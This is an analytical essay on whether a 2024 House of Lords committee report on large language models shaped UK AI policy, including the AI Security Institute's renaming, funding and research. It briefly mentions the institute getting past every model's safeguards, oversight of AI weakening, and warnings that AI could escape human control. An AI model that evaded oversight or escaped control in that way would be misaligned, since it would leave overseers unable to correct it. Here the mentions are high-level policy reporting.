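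Kyle's position on societal risks went against the report. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked AISI to "develop robust techniques to identify and mitigate societal risks". The committee worried about discrimination in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and about medical systems that misdiagnose patients from minority groups. It also wanted ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers. Kyle said in Munich that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

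His view has some merit. What counts as unfair is partly a political question, and a technical body might lose trust if it tried to settle it. Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at the AI company Hugging Face, had told the committee that complex social issues were "frankly impossible" to quantify or evaluate robustly. But the committee still asked AISI to do the work. The committee feared that competition would push companies to adopt LLMs before anyone had developed adequate safeguards.

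Keeping severe risks in the remit was consistent with the report. The committee had complained that these risks got too much attention, but it meant the balance across the whole government, and it wanted AISI itself to do more on catastrophic risk. It had also asked the institute to find ways to encourage developers to build systems that were safe by design. Stuart Russell had told members that adding security to a finished model "just does not work". The institute's success in getting around every model's safeguards partly supports his argument.

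The committee had also asked for better governance and transparency inside AISI to prevent regulatory capture, but Kyle announced no such measures. The press release on the institute's new remit also announced a commercial partnership between its parent department and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The committee had wanted safeguards for this sort of arrangement. A separate unit handled the partnership, however, and the partnership is not evidence that AISI was lenient with Anthropic.

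### Paris and Washington

The timing of the new name suggested a different explanation. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* noted that the UK and the US had refused earlier that week to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at an international summit in Paris. The British government cited concerns about global governance and national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. A few weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on safeguards for AI. Meyer concluded that the UK appeared to be "falling into lockstep" with Trump.

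This was an inference from the timing and the similar language, which is the better evidence. Trump's administration opposed diversity programmes, and Kyle's promise to stay out of bias and freedom of speech would have reassured it. He may have had the administration in mind, since he was speaking at an international conference and praised American companies for taking security risks seriously.

American influence explains the substance of the policy less well. Vance had dismissed safety as a subject, while Kyle warned of catastrophe if humans lost control of AI and ordered tests of models from every country, including the US. The institute's emphasis on security also predated Trump's return by more than a year. Kyle explained the new name, in the speech and again in the letter, by saying that it matched what the public would expect such an institute to do. None of the official documents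 attributes the decision to the Paris summit or to American policy. The US may well have influenced the name and how Kyle presented it, but there is little sign that it changed what the institute did about severe risks.

### Objections from researchers

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected to the loss of the work on bias. He told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to treat discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with the harms AISI had been meant to study. Kyle partly answered the second point in his letter to Onwurah, where he named the programmes that would continue in DSIT.

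The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was more worried about the work on security. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, thought the partnership with the defence laboratory showed that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence. She warned that these models have cyber vulnerabilities, and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial checks would clear such systems before they were ready, and called for safety evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

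Kyle described the laboratory's task as assessing models' dual-use capabilities (scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses). This is different from preparing models for the armed forces, so Khlaaf's fear went further than anything he had announced. Her point about independence is harder to dismiss. In his written statement, Kyle presented the institute's partnerships with AI companies as a strength because they allowed it to run scientific tests. AISI needs the companies' co-operation because it has no legal right to examine their models, but this also gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

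### Money and research since 2025

The institute's funding has grown under its new name. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it received an additional £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards. This equals half of the £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review. The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. The government's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown, as the companies will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

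Kyle said in Munich that the UK had the world's largest government team working on AI capabilities and risks, though he did not give a number. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute was still a directorate of DSIT that autumn, although ministers had promised in January 2025 to make it a statutory body.

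Much of the AI Security Institute's published work is about cyber-attacks. By May 2026 it had found that, in a narrow set of cyber tests, the length of the tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. It also found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Lords committee had worried about dangerous capabilities spreading through open models, and these results suggest that governments have less time to prepare than they did. The committee had also wanted the institute to investigate who is using the models, which these results do not show.

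Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords in February 2026, said that AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The institute still worked on some societal questions. It published large experiments in *Science* on how AI models persuade people, a subject relevant to the committee's concern about disinformation. In May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on societal resilience as well as on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Kyle's exclusion of bias was therefore narrower than Meyer's article implied.

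### The missing warning indicators

The institute has done some of the work needed to meet the committee's most urgent request, for warning indicators of a catastrophe. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of how the most advanced systems were developing, based on two years of test results. In May 2026 the institute published a study of how people oversee AI systems and how that oversight might weaken. The study is probably the closest it has come to the step-by-step account the committee wanted, though it covers only one kind of danger.

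The institute presented its trends report as an assessment of capabilities rather than a set of warning thresholds. A chart of improving cyber skills shows that the risk is rising, but someone still has to decide what level should cause alarm and what the government should do when a model reaches it. The committee's request therefore seems to have received at most a partial answer.

The institute's warnings have nevertheless become more serious. In 2024 the Lords had hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member quoted AISI on the possibility of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". That November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from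 AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their conclusion that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they were highly uncertain, but that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

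Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The first of the four principles he set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) was that AI should do what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The prime minister was still treating the ability to recognise danger as something for governments to agree on, nearly three years after the committee asked for warning indicators "as an immediate priority".

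## Whether the report influenced policy

Ministers can adopt a policy that resembles a committee's advice without having taken the advice. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that the Stowell report made a difference:

- A minister or official credits the committee with a decision. General thanks count for little, because ministers thank every committee.
- The government changes course after 2 February 2024 in a way it had not already planned.
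- A phrase or proposal particular to the committee turns up in government policy. More computing power would not qualify, since many people were asking for it.
- Nothing else explains the change better. Good timing proves little if ministers had another strong reason to act.

Civil servants may also draw on a report without ever mentioning it, so a lack of public evidence makes influence less likely but does not rule it out.

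### Four days in February 2024

DSIT first responded on the day the report came out, saying "We do not accept this". On 6 February it published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to the consultation on the 2023 White Paper. The reply offered £10 million to help regulators build AI expertise, £80 million for nine research hubs and a consultation on a register of AI risks. DSIT also promised to explore ways for rightsholders to find out whether developers had used their work. The committee had asked for similar measures on regulators, the register and copyright.

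Officials could not have designed and funded that package in four days, so the report cannot have caused much of it, but the inquiry behind it might have. By then the inquiry had been running for seven months, and members had shown how little officials could tell them about the central functions meant to support regulators. *Large language models*, UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, shows that Stowell wrote to DSIT's most senior official in September and November 2023 and to Viscount Camrose in December. This attention may have hurried the department, but DSIT had promised the central functions in March 2023, before the inquiry began.

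Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 6 February. Stowell asked why DSIT had rejected findings that seemed to have much in common with its own position. Donelan agreed that there was "a lot of commonality", but her takeaway from the report was that "there needs to be more emphasis on the risks", which was nearly the opposite of its main complaint.

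Stowell repeated the complaint about balance. Donelan disagreed, "because we have been prioritising innovation", and blamed the media for the gloomier tone. She conceded only that the government had changed its approach "slightly in terms of the machinery of government", which was less than her junior minister, Camrose, had admitted in November.

Donelan also refused to put near-term risks ahead of more remote ones. She said some dangers might be "a year off, two years off, or two months off", and that a government would be irresponsible to prepare only for those it could already see. She claimed to be meeting the committee's request on opportunity already, but rejected the reasoning behind its request on near-term risks.

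### The formal response and the letters

Donelan sent the committee the UK Government's formal response on 17 April, and Parliament published it on 2 May as *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). She wrote in her covering letter that getting the balance right was "a key priority". As evidence, she said the government had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI over a decade, including £1.5 billion for compute and £100 million for AISI.

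The comparison overstated the gap between compute and safety funding, because the £100 million was only about a quarter of AISI's budget to the end of the decade. Compute funding was still much larger, but ministers had committed to it in 2023, so it was not evidence that the government had responded to the report. It also only partly addressed a complaint about where ministers were directing their attention.

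In response to most recommendations, the government pointed to something it was already doing. For spin-outs, it cited an independent review from November 2023, whose recommendations it had accepted in full. For competition, it cited a bill already before Parliament. It rejected the proposal most closely associated with the report, a sovereign LLM, as "not suitable" and perhaps not feasible "at this stage". The committee had asked only for a study of the options, as Stowell had reminded Donelan in February.

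Of the report's recommendations, the government most clearly accepted the one on AISI's staff. It agreed that the institute needed a wide range of skills and promised to appoint "a diverse range of sociotechnical experts", meaning people who study how technology and society affect each other. But its response also said that AISI was already working with ethicists and researchers on societal questions. Any effect the report had on AISI's research into bias was short-lived, because Labour removed the subject from the institute's remit ten months later.

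The committee's questions also led the government to correct a claim about doctoral funding, though not to change its policy. In February, Lord Hall of Birkenhead told Donelan that University College London was worried about a fall in AI PhD places. She assured him that the total number of students would be maintained. In April the government admitted that public money would pay for fewer students at its AI doctoral training centres, because of inflation and higher stipends. It now only hoped that private funding would make up the difference.

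Stowell replied in a letter that Parliament published alongside the response. She welcomed the government's initiatives, "noting that a substantial proportion were conceived before the shift we identified". The committee dated that shift to between April 2023 and January 2024. Programmes that ministers had planned earlier were not evidence that they had kept a balance during those months or restored it afterwards.

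In her letter, Stowell noted "substantial similarities" between the response and the White Paper document of 6 February. This is further evidence against influence, because DSIT had more than two months to consider the committee's recommendations and still held much the same position as in the week they came out.

She criticised the government most harshly on copyright, calling its record "inadequate and deteriorating". Ministers had given AISI about £400 million and the prime minister's attention, but on copyright they had only held a series of roundtables, which failed. She also wanted stronger protection against regulatory capture than declarations of interest. But she was pleased that there was "more common ground" than DSIT's first comment had suggested.

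Donelan (2024) emphasised that common ground in her reply of 16 May. She wrote that the government's approach "aligns with much of the Committee's recommendations", and thanked the committee for recognising its "strategic focus on ensuring a balanced approach". Stowell had welcomed particular programmes and promised to keep them under close review, which was not quite the recognition Donelan described. In three and a half months, ministers had gone from rejecting the report to claiming that they agreed with much of it, with little change in policy, and they lost office seven weeks later.

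### The debate of November 2024

The House of Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, more than four months after Labour took power. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the official record, Stowell welcomed that ministers had acted on some of the committee's ideas for the register of AI risks. This was her most specific claim that the report had influenced policy.

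She did not say which ideas she meant. The claim is plausible, because the government told the committee in April that the register would cover both immediate and catastrophic risks, including bias and deliberate misuse, and the committee had wanted that breadth. But DSIT announced its consultation on the register four days after the report, and had already recruited the team to run it by then. The committee had also asked for a public register, and the April response describes the register without promising to publish it. At most, the committee seems to have affected some of the details.

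Stowell also praised DSIT for publishing the conflicts of interest of senior figures. This may be the better example of the report influencing policy. The committee had asked for public assurances about conflicts of interest after high-profile AI appointments, an unusual request in a report on language models, and in May Stowell was still complaining that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards. However, departments have other reasons to publish such declarations, and she did not connect the decision to the report.

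Most of her speech was about what Labour should do next. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, answered her and other peers:

| Request | Vallance's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bold and optimistic vision for AI | AI was an opportunity that the government wished to seize; the Action Plan would come "very soon" | Accepted |
| Competition as an explicit aim of AI policy | A competition law passed in May 2024 would give the regulator more tools | Left open |
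| Mandatory safety tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models | New binding requirements for a handful of developers; voluntary testing was "the correct" model | Partly accepted |
| No close alignment with EU rules | The UK's approach was closer to that of the US | Accepted |
| Better support for regulators | A new Regulatory Innovation Office would help | Accepted in principle |
| Transparency and enforcement on copyright | A formal consultation would begin shortly | Left open |
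| A rethink on the cancelled Edinburgh supercomputer | It was a different kind of computing from AI compute, and both mattered | Left open |
| A sovereign LLM | The point was "crucial" | Left open |

Vallance called the report excellent, but the points he agreed with were mostly existing policy. In July, Peter Kyle had commissioned the Action Plan, and DSIT had promised that its legislation would apply only to "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models", the limit Stowell was now requesting. When a Conservative peer asked whether Labour would keep regulation friendly to innovation, Vallance said it would and referred to a review he had carried out when he was the government's chief scientific adviser.

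His answer on testing did not make clear whether Labour meant to make it compulsory. He said that a new law would build on the companies' voluntary commitments, but he defended a voluntary model for the tests themselves. The committee had called reliance on such commitments naïve.

Some peers thought the report was too optimistic. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the committee had devoted only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs to existential risk, and asked what the government was doing about the danger of humans losing control of AI. Vallance replied that experts disagreed sharply about this danger and that a central team was monitoring the risks. Closing the debate, Stowell said that the committee had taken risk seriously but had also seen a "power struggle" among technology companies behind some of the warnings. She wanted opportunities to lead policy, with the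 government reducing risks as it went along. This favoured growth more strongly than the report's recommendations suggest.

### Who claimed credit for the Action Plan

Stowell could have claimed some of the credit for the newly published Action Plan when the Lords discussed it on 16 January 2025, but she did not mention the report. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), she welcomed the plan on the committee's behalf, apart from the recommendation on copyright, and asked how ministers would stop it from strengthening companies that already dominated the market. Vallance thanked her "for her input to date", particularly on copyright, but named no decision that her input had affected.

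According to Hansard (2025), another peer, the Conservative Lord Markham, said that Camrose had "kicked off" Matt Clifford's plan while a minister. Kyle had told the Commons three days earlier that he had asked Clifford in July 2024 to prepare it. Markham gave no evidence for his version, and he did not mention the committee either. If he was right, the plan began under the government that the committee had accused of neglecting opportunity, which would make it slightly more plausible that the report played a part.

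Journalists credited Labour with the shift. ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* described the new policy as less cautious than the previous government's and said Kyle had commissioned it. No academic study appears to have traced the plan, or the renaming of AISI, to the committee.

Stowell made a broader claim in June 2025, when the Lords debated the final report from her time as the committee's chair. Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025) records her saying that the committee's work over three years "has had impact". She said this while thanking colleagues and staff, and gave no examples. Lord McNally, another member, said the committee had played an important part in "informing this debate". That is probably true, but informing a debate is much easier than changing a policy.

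### Was the committee satisfied?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI and creative technology scaleups: less talk, more action* on 3 February 2025, three weeks after the Action Plan. A scale-up is a young company that is past its first stage and growing quickly. Stowell later said that the report drew heavily on the inquiry into language models.

When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee announced the report in *UK risks becoming an 'incubator economy'* (2025), members warned that promising British companies were moving abroad or selling to foreign buyers. Research Live's *Reforms needed to support UK AI, says Lords committee* quoted Stowell on the "complex spaghetti" of public schemes meant to help them. These complaints concerned finance and the organisation of support, which the language model report had covered only briefly.

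By June, Stowell considered the Action Plan "a good start". She was pleased that the Edinburgh supercomputer would now receive £750 million, but said the government's "hokey-cokey" over the project had wasted valuable time. Ministers had missed their spring deadline for a long-term compute strategy. She called their response to the scale-ups report "thin", said businesses were still confused about AI regulation, and felt "a horrible sense of déjà vu" about another round of talks on copyright.

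Sixteen months after the report, Stowell was still asking for progress on compute, regulation, competition and copyright, which had all been among its main subjects. This does not prove that ministers had ignored the report, because select committees seldom say they are satisfied. The funding for compute came closest to a success, but it largely restored what Labour had cancelled.

### Other explanations

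Labour's wish for economic growth explains the Action Plan much better than the Lords report does. Kyle began his statement on the plan with the government's promise to "grow the economy, backing British business". In his foreword to the government's response, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that AI would "turbocharge every mission" in his wider programme. Vallance told peers that the plan served two of these missions, growth and a better health service. Given these priorities, the new government had good reason to want an AI growth plan even without the Lords report.

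The two explanations are easiest to separate on subjects where the committee wanted something that a growth programme would not obviously supply. It wanted protection for copyright holders, stronger powers for regulators to investigate and punish, and safeguards against regulatory capture. The Action Plan either left these out or leaned the other way. Labour also began by shelving £1.3 billion of computing projects, which a government acting on the committee's advice would have been unlikely to do.

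Labour's promise of binding rules for the most powerful models might have come from the Lords, but there were other possible sources. Vallance described it as a manifesto commitment, and Sunak's government had made a case for "targeted binding requirements" in its White Paper document of 6 February 2024.

Much of the advice on growth was older than the report, so the change of government does not fully explain the shift in policy. Professor Zoubin Ghahramani, who gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, had reviewed the UK's computing needs in 2023. He concluded that public investment in AI compute was "seriously lagging" and recommended immediate investment and a national body to co-ordinate it. The committee also cited the report by Tony Blair and William Hague and papers that the AI Council had written in 2023, before ministers closed it. The committee's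 complaint about a turn towards safety came from witnesses such as Wendy Hall.

Select committees normally collect what experts are already recommending and put Parliament's authority behind it, which makes their own contribution difficult to isolate. In this case, the earlier advice had a more direct route to policy than through the committee. Clifford's footnotes cite the Tony Blair Institute but never the committee, and Vallance brought the recommendations of his own review into government.

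The case that the report influenced policy is even weaker for the renaming of AISI. The committee never asked for a new name, and American politics offers at least a partial explanation for the change. Ending the institute's work on bias also went against the committee's advice.

The report may still have had a less visible effect. Two Labour members of the committee, Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill and Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined after the report was finished, used the November debate to urge their own minister to adopt its recommendations. Knight endorsed the call for a more balanced approach. But Clifford had been due to deliver his recommendations two months earlier, so the debate came too late to have much effect on his proposals. It could have affected the government's response to him, but that response does not mention the committee.
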